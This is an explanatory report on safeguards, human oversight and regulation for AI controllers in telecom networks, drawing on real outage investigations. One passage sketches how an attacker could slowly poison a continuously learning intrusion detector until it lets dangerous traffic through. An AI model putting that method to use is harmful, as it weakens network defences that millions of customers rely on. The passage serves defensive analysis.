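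Staging suits a new version of a controller or a new policy. It is much less useful for the individual decisions a controller makes every second, and it fails if the first piece of equipment can spread the error itself. Three large outages, none of which the operator or investigators attributed to AI, show how this can happen and how long recovery can take:

| | AT&T, February 2024 | Rogers, July 2022 | Orange, October 2026 |
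|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One misconfigured network element | A deleted filter on routers | Equipment in the new core network |
| Time from change to failure | 3 minutes | About 2 minutes | Not published |
| Affected | More than 125 million devices | More than 12 million customers | An unpublished share of 21.6 million mobile customers |
| Time to full recovery | At least 12 hours | About 26 hours | Nearly 10 hours |

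*February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), from the US communications regulator, the FCC, describes an outage that began when an AT&T employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the live network during routine maintenance at 2:42 a.m. The next network element lacked the controls that would have contained the error, so it passed the error on. The network then automatically entered "protect mode", which was meant to keep the failure from spreading to other systems, and disconnected every device from voice and 5G data. The outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to emergency services.

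Protect mode, a guardrail, cut off AT&T's customers nationwide. It may have prevented something worse, but the FCC gives no estimate of that. Designers of guardrails for AI controllers should therefore decide what happens after a guardrail triggers. Disconnecting everything a bad command might affect can do more damage than the command, whereas blocking only that command and keeping the old setting harms nobody who already had service.

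Staff at Rogers, a Canadian operator, were in the sixth of seven phases of a core network upgrade when they deleted a filter that controlled which routing information some routers passed on to the core. A flood of this information overloaded the core routers, and mobile, home internet and business services failed across Canada. Rogers had not limited how much routing information the core routers accepted. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), commissioned by the Canadian regulator, found that such a limit could have prevented the failure.

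Software contributed to the decision to go ahead. Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk algorithm rated the change in the sixth phase as low risk because the first phases had gone well. Staff therefore didn't have to test the change in a laboratory, examine it more closely or get approval from higher up. Xona Partners say industry practice requires these steps for such a change.

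The algorithm made two mistakes that an operator could repeat with an AI controller. First, it relied on only five successes, which are very little evidence. Even if all the phases had been alike, five successes in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 45%. Second, it treated the phases as alike when Rogers had made different changes in different phases. A staged rollout produces evidence because each stage makes the same change to more equipment. An operator reasons in the same way as the algorithm if it gives a controller more freedom because the controller has performed well for a year of ordinary days.

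Xona Partners don't present this algorithm as AI, and a simple scoring formula could have produced the same result. Rogers has since replaced it with one that would have rated the change as high risk. Xona Partners call the new algorithm complex and say that its quality will only become clear with use. They also advise Rogers to audit its automation tools continuously, in case errors or poor data in the tools cause an outage.

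### Why recovery can take hours

Some routers can automatically undo a bad configuration change. An engineer has to confirm each new configuration within a set time. If the new settings cut off the engineer's access, the engineer can't confirm them, and the router returns to its previous configuration. An operator could require the same confirmation from an AI controller, so that the router would reverse a change that disconnected the controller from the network.

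Rogers had not configured automatic rollback on the routers involved. Xona Partners say it is unclear whether rollback would have helped with the routers where the error began, so it is not a complete safeguard. It can also fail if an engineer or a controller confirms a change before the damage becomes visible.

Engineers at Rogers faced a worse problem because they managed the network through the same core network that had just failed. They couldn't reach the routers remotely or read the error logs, and many couldn't phone each other because they used Rogers phones. The company had to send people to the sites, along with SIM cards from other operators. Engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Rogers had made several changes that same night, and technicians at first concentrated on the core routers that had crashed, although the error was on the routers that had flooded them.

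An AI controller could make diagnosis harder. If it made hundreds of changes an hour, engineers would have many more possible causes to check than they did at Rogers, unless the operator kept good records and could freeze all controllers when trouble started. AI might also make diagnosis easier by searching those records much faster than people can. Van der Vorst and colleagues note that a wrong AI diagnosis can delay repairs by sending technicians to the wrong place. They suggest running the diagnosis several times, leaving out a different subsystem's data each time, to see whether the conclusion changes. At Rogers, a system that depended on the missing logs could not have done this in the first hours.

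AT&T took nearly two hours to undo the change and at least 12 hours to restore service. After it removed the faulty element, phones across the country tried to register with the network at the same moment and overwhelmed the systems that handle registrations. At a hypothetical rate of 10,000 registrations a second, 125 million devices would need almost three and a half hours to register, even if every attempt succeeded. Retries after failed attempts make the queue longer.

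Rogers had learned from an outage in 2021 that it is risky to let all phones reconnect at once. In its 2022 outage it let them back on gradually, and Xona Partners credit this with a smoother recovery. A rollback plan for an AI controller therefore has to cover how users reconnect as well as how settings are restored. If an energy-saving controller has wrongly put a thousand cells to sleep, it should probably wake them in stages.

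Orange's outage suggests that the cause of a failure can also be hard to find, though the evidence is much thinner. From about 11:20 a.m. on 21 October 2026, many of its customers in France lost calls, texts and mobile data. Clubic's *Fin de la panne Orange et Sosh* (2026) reports that the next day Orange blamed equipment in its new core network and ruled out a cyberattack. ChannelNews' *Panne générale chez Orange et Sosh* (2026) quotes the operator as saying that it doesn't yet understand the cause.

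According to the technology site Numerama, as reported in Journal de l'Économie's *« J'ai retrouvé du signal en pleine panne Orange »* (2026), Orange had tried that morning to move some subscribers to a new 5G core. The move failed and left them on neither the old core nor the new one, and Orange could not easily move them back. WebTimeMedias' *Panne géante du réseau mobile d'Orange*, also citing Numerama, adds that staff had to resynchronise customers' lines one by one and later in waves. Orange hasn't confirmed this account. If it is right, restoring the old settings was not enough, because the change had also altered individual subscribers' records. An operator should know whether an action is reversible before a controller takes it, and should set stricter conditions for irreversible actions.

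A *fallback controller* is a simpler program that takes over when the AI has failed or when nobody trusts its output. If the AI saves energy by switching off carriers, the fallback could be a single rule that keeps every carrier on, which wastes electricity but is easy to understand and test. The fallback should not depend on the same model, cloud service or telemetry as the AI, or it may fail for the same reason. Engineers also need to practise the handover. If the AI has been running a busy area with half the carriers off, a fallback designed for a fully powered network starts in conditions it was not built to handle.

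Leaving equipment switched on can also be unsafe. During the Rogers outage, the base stations kept transmitting although the core network had failed. As a result, many phones stayed connected to Rogers instead of switching to another operator's network to make emergency calls. The FCC describes a similar problem at AT&T, where phones in emergency-only mode could call 911 through other companies' towers but not through AT&T's. Those callers would have been better off if the base stations had stopped transmitting completely instead of appearing to work.

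### What these outages can and can't establish about AI

The three outages are good evidence for the last two premises as statements about networks. One wrong change at a shared point, whether made by a person or a program, can disconnect millions of people within minutes, and recovery can take most of a day.

The AT&T and Rogers outages provide no evidence about how often AI makes the kind of change that caused them. They also can't show how likely an error is to spread, because an error that stopped at ten cells would not have led to a regulator's report. Both outages began in central systems, whereas most of the AI deployments that operators have described publicly adjust the radio network. The outages are closely comparable to an AI failure only if an operator lets an AI controller change core routing or subscriber records.

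The AT&T outage is an argument for automation. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody did, and a second employee loaded it into the network. In a later notice to operators about managing network changes, the FCC said the practices it was recommending had existed for almost a decade or more. Software can enforce a review rule every time by refusing to load unreviewed changes. This check doesn't need AI, and it would be just as useful for changes that come from an AI controller.

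An AI-caused outage would be difficult to recognise from what operators publish. "A failure of equipment in our core network" could describe a broken circuit board or a bad decision by software running on the equipment. Nothing in the reports about Orange points to AI, but a statement that brief would read much the same if AI had been the cause.

### From a security error to an outage

An AI system that defends a network can fail by missing an attack or by treating healthy equipment as hostile.

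Van der Vorst and colleagues consider AI that detects attacks less risky than AI that controls the network directly. If an AI firewall misses an attack, they argue, the operator is no worse off than without it. If it raises a false alarm, the harm will in many cases be smaller than the benefit of catching real attacks. This reasoning holds when the detector adds warnings to existing defences, but not when the operator has retired the older defence or reduced its security staff because the AI seemed to work. The AI may then miss an attack that the old system would have stopped.

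A system that keeps learning can also learn to miss attacks. The study describes an attacker who sends a little dangerous traffic, then gradually more, until the model accepts it as normal and lets it through. The attacker could then take control of an application on the RIC. Each increase might look harmless to an engineer who compares today's traffic only with yesterday's, so the operator should also compare it with a fixed reference from months ago.

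Openness about how a defence works can help attackers as well as engineers. Van der Vorst and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows a security system's precise rules can search them for gaps. But an attacker who alters the internals of an opaque model may stay undetected for longer. The sensible compromise for an operator is to let its own engineers inspect the system and keep the exact thresholds secret.

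False alarms become dangerous when the system can act on them. Suppose a defence system can isolate a cell it believes is compromised, and five neighbouring cells are each at 75% load. After a false alarm, the system isolates one of them, and its traffic moves to the other four, raising their load to about 94%. If the system treats a sudden jump in load as suspicious, it may isolate a second cell. The remaining three would then need 125% of their capacity, and people in the area would start to lose service, even though there was no attacker and each decision followed from the telemetry.

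An attacker who can't break into a cell may be able to exploit the same chain by making the cell look compromised, for instance with interference or false reports, so that the operator's own defences switch it off. A software update could accidentally have the same effect if it changed the telemetry of thousands of cells at once and made them all look abnormal.

The operator can give the defence system milder responses, such as rejecting configuration commands from a suspicious cell while letting the cell go on serving phones. The operator could also allow the system to isolate one cell in any cluster but require an engineer's approval for a second. If the attack is real, though, the attacker keeps a foothold while the engineer decides. Telenor's Terje Jensen told TelecomTV that the newest AI models could create crisis scenarios that operators' recovery plans don't cover, and that Telenor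 is reviewing its own plans. Telenor also wants suppliers to report vulnerabilities before a fix exists, so that it can take other protective measures, such as activating firewalls.

### When is human approval too slow?

AT&T and T-Mobile both use AI that acts on their networks, but neither is ready to give it full control. AT&T's chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters in October 2026 that full control was still "years away" because complex problems need people. AT&T lets software analyse trouble tickets and, in some cases, carry out the repair. Its safeguards include encryption, stronger login checks and human oversight of access to data. This oversight mainly protects information, and Reuters doesn't report a rule that an engineer must approve critical network changes.

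T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, said the company was investing more in how it monitors and reacts. He also said that during a winter storm in January 2026, its self-organising network, which adjusts antennas to cover for failed sites, restored coverage to about 66% of customers within an hour and 90% within eight hours, in most cases before the power came back. These are the company's own figures, and there is no comparison with what engineers would have achieved. But speed mattered, because waiting for approval would have left people without a signal for longer during the storm.

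Approval is worth the wait when

p × k × L > W

where p is the chance that the change is wrong, k the share of wrong changes that the engineer would catch, L the harm from a wrong change and W the harm from waiting. Suppose 5,000 people have no coverage and a review takes 12 minutes, so W is 1,000 user-hours. A wrong tilt would cut off 2,000 others for an hour, the chance of that is 1%, and the engineer would catch 80% of such errors. The review saves 16 user-hours on average and costs 1,000.

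For a planned change to core routing, the comparison instead favors review. If the change has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disconnecting 12 million people for 20 hours, and review catches the same 80% of errors, review prevents an average of 192,000 user-hours of lost service. Waiting until the next day does almost no harm. An operator therefore has little reason to let a controller skip approval for such a change, however well the controller has performed.

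The value of k may fall over time. Van der Vorst and colleagues warn that people grow used to a system that is usually right and stop checking it properly, so the system operates as if no human were reviewing it. An engineer who spends two minutes on each of 200 proposals a day spends almost seven hours reviewing. If one proposal in a thousand is wrong, the engineer sees a wrong one every five days on average, among 999 correct ones. The operator could measure k by occasionally inserting proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how many the engineer rejects.

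A common alternative is to let the controller act and let a person stop it. Van der Vorst and colleagues doubt that people can always understand the consequences of a decision and intervene in time. The outages support this doubt for shared systems, where a change can disconnect the network before anyone can respond. AT&T's network shut down three minutes after the change, and Rogers staff took more than two hours to reach their operations centre.

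The hardest decisions are both urgent and far-reaching, such as isolating part of the core network during an attack. Waiting may let the attack spread, and a mistake may disconnect millions of people. For these decisions, people can agree in advance which parts the system may isolate, for how long and on what evidence, and rehearse the recovery. The system can then act within seconds inside those limits, but needs human approval to exceed them.

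## Laws, standards and certification

Operators adopt most safeguards against AI errors by choice. The EU's detailed AI law probably does not cover most network controllers. UK law makes operators responsible for failures of their networks whether or not AI played a part. India has a standard format for recording AI failures, but the notice that introduced it does not make it mandatory. The industry's own schemes are also voluntary.

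| Regime | Whom it binds | Reliability | Consistency | Interpretability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy and robustness | Steady performance over the system's life | Interpretable output, logs, human oversight | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| UK telecoms security duties | Providers of public networks and services | Measures against loss of availability or performance | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | In force |
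| India's TEC 57090:2025 | Nobody has to report | Format for recording failures | Field for the version of the AI | Fields for cause and transparency | Official standard since April 2026 |
| TM Forum certification | Operators that apply | Evidence of controls and monitoring | Nothing specific announced | Evidence of who authorised a decision | In development |
| 3GPP AI management | Companies that adopt it | Performance reports | Tests of new models | No required explanation | Published |

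### Is a network controller high-risk under the EU AI Act?

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, one group of these, listed in Annex III, is AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Recital 55, in the Act's preamble, takes its definition of critical digital infrastructure from a 2022 directive that includes public telecoms networks. These networks therefore qualify, but it is difficult to decide whether a controller is a safety component of one.

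The Act describes a safety component more broadly in Article 3(14) than in Recital 55. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, an AI system qualifies under Article 3(14) if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure could endanger them. Recital 55 describes systems that directly protect people, property or the physical infrastructure but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

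These descriptions give different answers for different controllers:

- *A radio controller* that saves energy or adjusts antenna tilt is probably not a safety component, because its purpose is efficiency or better service. A bad setting could stop someone from calling an ambulance, which might satisfy Article 3(14). But on that reading almost every part of a phone network would be a safety component. A controller sold specifically to keep emergency calls working after a storm would have a better claim.
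- *A core-network controller* is the hardest case. Its failure could cut off emergency calls for millions of people, which fits Article 3(14). But if the network can't route calls without it, recital 55 points the other way.
- *An intrusion detector* falls outside the category if it serves only cybersecurity. An agent that also reroutes traffic after ordinary faults might lose that exclusion.

Under Recital 55, the more a network depends on a controller, the weaker the case for calling it a safety component, even though its failure would do more damage. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, so a court could still decide that a core-network controller is high-risk. AI that detects fires at a site full of core routers is much more clearly high-risk, although it never changes a network setting.

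An AI system can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already falls under EU safety law, such as radio equipment. This applies only if that law requires an outside body to assess the product, so it is unlikely to cover software that an operator buys separately for a RIC.

The European Commission published draft guidance on classifying high-risk AI in May 2026, about three months after its deadline. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises three points in the drafts that matter for operators. First, classification depends on the purpose the developer intends. Second, human review doesn't change the classification, so an LLM agent with a high-risk purpose would stay high-risk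 even if engineers approved all its changes. Third, regulators should treat AI systems that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, which prevents a supplier from avoiding the rules by splitting a controller into small agents.

### What Articles 12 to 15 require

Articles 12 to 15 set the technical requirements for a system that does count as high-risk:

- *Article 12* requires automatic logs throughout the system's life, detailed enough to help people identify dangerous situations and monitor how it works.
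- *Article 13* requires output that users can interpret. The developer's instructions must give the system's accuracy, its limitations and any foreseeable conditions that could make it less accurate.
- *Article 14* requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it.
- *Article 15* requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must cope as well as possible with faults, including those caused by other systems, and resist poisoned data and adversarial inputs.

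The Act sets no minimum reliability score, so a developer could report a high average accuracy that hides failures in storms. But Article 13 would require the developer to warn the operator about these failures if they were foreseeable, and a plot of where and when the training data was collected might make them foreseeable.

Article 15 also requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life. This seems to mean that its accuracy shouldn't decline, not that it must give the same answer every time. An LLM agent whose diagnosis changed between runs could therefore comply if its average accuracy stayed steady. The article's reference to faults caused by other systems is more useful because it gives developers a reason to test for conflicts between controllers.

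The Act's interpretability requirements are modest. Article 13 doesn't require a computed explanation, such as Shapley values, or a test of whether an explanation is faithful. Article 12 doesn't clearly require enough data to rerun a decision. Article 14 doesn't require an engineer to approve every change, so an xApp that makes hundreds of changes a minute could comply if engineers could stop it and return the cells to safe settings.

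The developer has to compile technical documentation as evidence of compliance. For critical infrastructure, the developer then assesses compliance itself, and no outside body has to check the system before it goes into service. Operators that use the system must follow its instructions for use, keep its logs and assign people to oversee it. An operator that builds its own controller also has the developer's duties.

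These duties do not apply yet. PLMJ's *Classification of high risk AI systems* reports that the start date for Annex III systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for product safety components has moved back a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already in service when the duties begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Operators and regulators may disagree about whether retraining counts as a significant design change, since it can produce a very different control policy without changing the software.

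Developers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents. For infrastructure, the Act defines these as a "serious and irreversible disruption" of its management or operation. Agarwal and Nene object that this definition would miss gradual loss of quality, unequal service and other common AI failures. It might also miss a large outage that engineers can reverse, such as the Rogers outage in Canada, which lasted about 26 hours. If an AI failure caused a similar outage in Europe, developers might have to report it only if someone died or suffered serious harm, for instance because an emergency call failed. The OECD's definition of an AI incident also covers disruption of critical infrastructure but doesn't require it to be irreversible.

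### The UK's security duties

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which amended the Communications Act 2003, requires providers of public networks and services to take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify and reduce the risk of a *security compromise*, prepare for one and limit its effects. The definition of a compromise includes anything that harms the availability, performance or functionality of the network, even if no attacker is involved.

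If an energy-saving controller wrongly put a thousand cells to sleep, the Act would treat this as a security compromise, just as it would a cyberattack with the same result. The operator would have to report it to Ofcom, the communications regulator, if the effect was significant. The operator's duty would remain even if the supplier's model was at fault. Ofcom can demand information and order tests, but the Act does not separately require repeatable outputs or explanations. If two controllers kept switching a carrier on and off, the Act would apply only because of the effect on the service.

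A government code of practice gives larger operators technical guidance on these duties. It was first issued in 2022, before operators gave LLM agents access to their networks. Ofcom's AI strategy (2026) doesn't mention the code. Ofcom says it will keep using its existing powers to deal with security and resilience risks from AI in networks, and that companies can deploy AI without its approval if they are confident they can do so responsibly.

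Ofcom's plans for 2026–27 consist mostly of research. It is studying how operators use AI to predict faults and manage performance, and how transparent and explainable these systems are. The results may lead to new expectations in its guidance on network resilience. Ofcom is also asking operators whether security rules discourage them from using AI for defence, so the research could lead to looser requirements as well as stricter ones.

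Ofcom classes LLM agents that maintain and optimise networks as a "potential future use case". This classification may be out of date, because Deutsche Telekom's agent went live in Germany in November 2025. Ofcom also identifies a practical problem with its own approach, which is that an operator may struggle to report an incident properly if nobody can explain why an agent made a decision.

### India's definition and incident database

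India has no general AI law. Its telecoms rules require operators to report security incidents within six hours, but Agarwal and Nene found that these rules define an incident by its risk to cybersecurity. An older rule on cyber incidents is broad enough to cover a complete outage caused by AI. None of these rules would cover a forecasting model that slowly went out of date and gave one district poor service for months, and the data protection law would apply only if personal data leaked.

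Agarwal and Nene therefore propose a separate category, the *telecommunications AI incident*. It is any event or malfunction involving AI in a telecom network or service, deliberate or accidental, that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

1. disruption, degradation or manipulation of telecom functions
2. unauthorised access to network resources or data, or their alteration or misuse
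3. bias, vulnerabilities or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes
4. harm to people, property or the environment

The definition covers failures that security rules miss, such as an AI system scheduling a software upgrade for the busiest hour or restoring service to hospitals last. But it sets no minimum level of harm, so each of the example network's 864 daily errors would count if it degraded service for even a second. If an LLM agent gave two different answers to the same question, that might also count as an unpredictable outcome. Agarwal and Nene would make reporting compulsory only for high-risk failures, so the threshold for high risk would matter more than the definition.

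Reports are useful for comparison only if operators describe failures in the same way. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose a form with 30 fields. They include:

- the date, place, affected people and sectors
- the AI application's name, version, technology and purpose
- the companies that developed and deployed it
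- the severity and causes of the incident
- eight kinds of harm, from physical injury to reputational damage

Two large public databases of AI incidents, which held 759 and 1,009 incidents in September 2024, had no field for the application's version, the severity or the cause. A version field could help investigators find out whether an update caused a series of failures at different operators.

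The proposal also sorts incidents by type, affected system, severity and cause. The four causes are misconfigured AI, errors in predictive maintenance, security vulnerabilities and human error in design or oversight. Neither distribution shift nor conflict between controllers has its own category. If two applications that each worked correctly kept switching a carrier on and off, an operator might record the cause as misconfiguration, and an analyst who later searched the database for conflicts would not find the case. The proposal also has no field for the telemetry the controller received or for other controllers active at the time, though an operator could include these in the summary, which is limited to 250 words.

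Agarwal works at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), India's telecoms standards body, which has issued a standard on the same subject, TEC 57090:2025. The standard's fields may differ in detail from the proposal's. India's Department of Telecommunications (2026) made it an official standard under the Telecommunications Act 2023, in a notice published on 24 April 2026 that took effect the same day. The notice doesn't require operators to report AI incidents, set a deadline or specify who will run a database. India therefore has an official format for incident records, but would need a further rule to require operators to submit them.

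TEC has also worked on a standard for rating the robustness of AI systems in telecom networks. The April notice doesn't include this standard and so gave it no legal status.

### TM Forum's certification and survey

In October 2026 TM Forum and Accenture announced the Trustworthy AI Governance Certification. TeleSemana's *TM Forum y Accenture preparan una certificación de gobernanza de IA* (2026) says the certification is still in development and has no release date, although some reports described the announcement as a launch. Ten operators are founding participants, according to TelecomTV, and Amazon Web Services and the software company ServiceNow support the scheme.

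The certification will assess an operator's policies, people, processes and technical controls. An applicant would have to document who authorises automated decisions, which controls apply, how staff supervise the system and what evidence remains when several agents exchange information. This would address the problem of logs that record an action but not who permitted it. The certification would cover how an organisation manages AI, not how well a particular controller works. An operator with excellent procedures could still run an energy-saving model that fails in storms, although those procedures should make it more likely that someone notices the failure.

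ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, already works in a similar way. WAM's *etisalat UAE becomes first telecom operator in MENA region* (2026) reports that etisalat UAE was certified to it in October 2026 after an independent assessment. The standard also covers the organisation's risk assessments, oversight and monitoring. TM Forum's scheme could add to this if it covers network-specific issues, such as whether the operator has tested its controllers together.

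TM Forum justifies its certification with the survey in which 72% of operators thought their AI was trustworthy but only 14% could produce evidence. Mark Newman, TM Forum's chief analyst, specifies in *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* that the 14% can produce evidence for outsiders to review, and that they make up about a fifth of the operators that trusted their AI.

Newman describes the sample as AI decision-makers in 130 operators, while TM Forum's *Trust and assurance* refers to 130 leaders in operators, which could include several people from one company. If each respondent counts once, about 94 (72%) were confident and 18 (14%) had evidence. For a random sample of that size, the margins of error would be about eight and six percentage points respectively, so the gap is far too large to be chance. It is less certain that the gap holds for operators in general, because people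 who agree to answer questions about AI governance may not be typical.

Developing Telecoms gave a slightly different figure, 18%, in its report of a speech by TM Forum's chief executive in June 2026. That may be a count misread as a percentage, since 18 people are 14% of 130. The gap is more than 50 points with either figure.

The survey measures what respondents believe and can document, not how their AI performs. The amount of reviewable evidence an operator has may therefore not reflect how reliable its controller is. One result runs against TM Forum's interest in promoting its certification. TM Forum had expected operators to be deploying AI faster than they could govern it, but Newman reports that deployment and governance were moving roughly in step. Operators were short of evidence that the rules worked in practice.

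### What 3GPP's specifications let an operator monitor

Some of that evidence could come from 3GPP's specification for managing AI, TS 28.105. It defines a common way for different suppliers' products to exchange information about a model with the operator's management system. It covers a model's training, testing, trial in an emulated network, deployment and use. An operator can request training or a test, receive a report on the model's performance, load a chosen model and turn it on or off.

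A common interface helps with reliability and version stability. For example, an operator could test a retrained load-forecasting model before loading it, compare its reported error with the old model's, and deactivate it if the error rose in service. The interface also saves the operator from building a separate monitoring system for every supplier.

The 3GPP specification provides a way to report measurements but lets the operator decide what results are acceptable. If the operator asks only for average error, the report will not show failures in rare conditions. Performance reports also do not explain individual decisions or show that two controllers are working against each other. 3GPP specifications are legally binding only where a law or contract refers to them, so operators need to specify the reports they want in their purchasing contracts.

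### Do network controllers need rules of their own?

A sound argument for Ofcom's approach is that subscribers lose the same service whether an engineer, a simple script or a neural network caused the outage, and operators already have to prevent outages from all three. A rule for AI would also have to define which systems it covers, and it may leave out harmful software. For example, the algorithm that underrated the risk of Rogers' upgrade may have been only a scoring formula, which such a rule might not cover. The EU's attempt to define coverage could subject a fire detector to heavy requirements while exempting the controller that routes a network's calls.

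General rules work less well for harm that never becomes an outage. An operator might run a beam-selection model for years with poor results in one part of a city, and no single day would be bad enough to report. UK law would at least recognise this as a loss of performance, while India's security rules would not. Agarwal and Nene argue that AI makes such failures different in kind because it works at scale, changes as it learns and is hard to inspect. Older automation can also spread an error widely, so scale is a weak reason for special treatment. The other two reasons are stronger, because a model's behaviour can change without anyone editing a rule, and investigators may have no rule to read afterwards.

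General rules also do little to help operators learn from one another. If an outage report leaves out a controller's part in the failure, other operators using the same supplier's model get no warning. Adding a few questions to existing outage reports would fix much of this with little extra work: whether a controller had made or recommended a recent change, which version it was, whether a guardrail had triggered and which other controllers were running. For smaller errors, regulators could ask for totals by place and type of condition. If it reported each error separately, the example network would file about 315,000 reports a year, and clusters of errors would be harder to see than in totals.

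Operators can answer those questions only if they kept the records before the incident. This is the strongest argument for a duty specific to AI, because ordinary outage rules apply too late to create the missing evidence. The TM Forum survey offers some support for such a duty. Rakhee Chachra, a researcher at IBM, told Newman that regulation was associated with better preparation for AI risks. This correlation counts against the claim that regulation only adds paperwork, although operators in strictly regulated countries may simply be larger or richer.

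The case for requiring a regulator's approval before each deployment is much weaker. A regulator, like any other tester, could not certify how a model would behave in an event that has not been recorded, and each approval would apply to only one version of the model. An operator that retrained weekly would need 52 approvals a year for each controller, or would have to keep using an outdated model while it waited.
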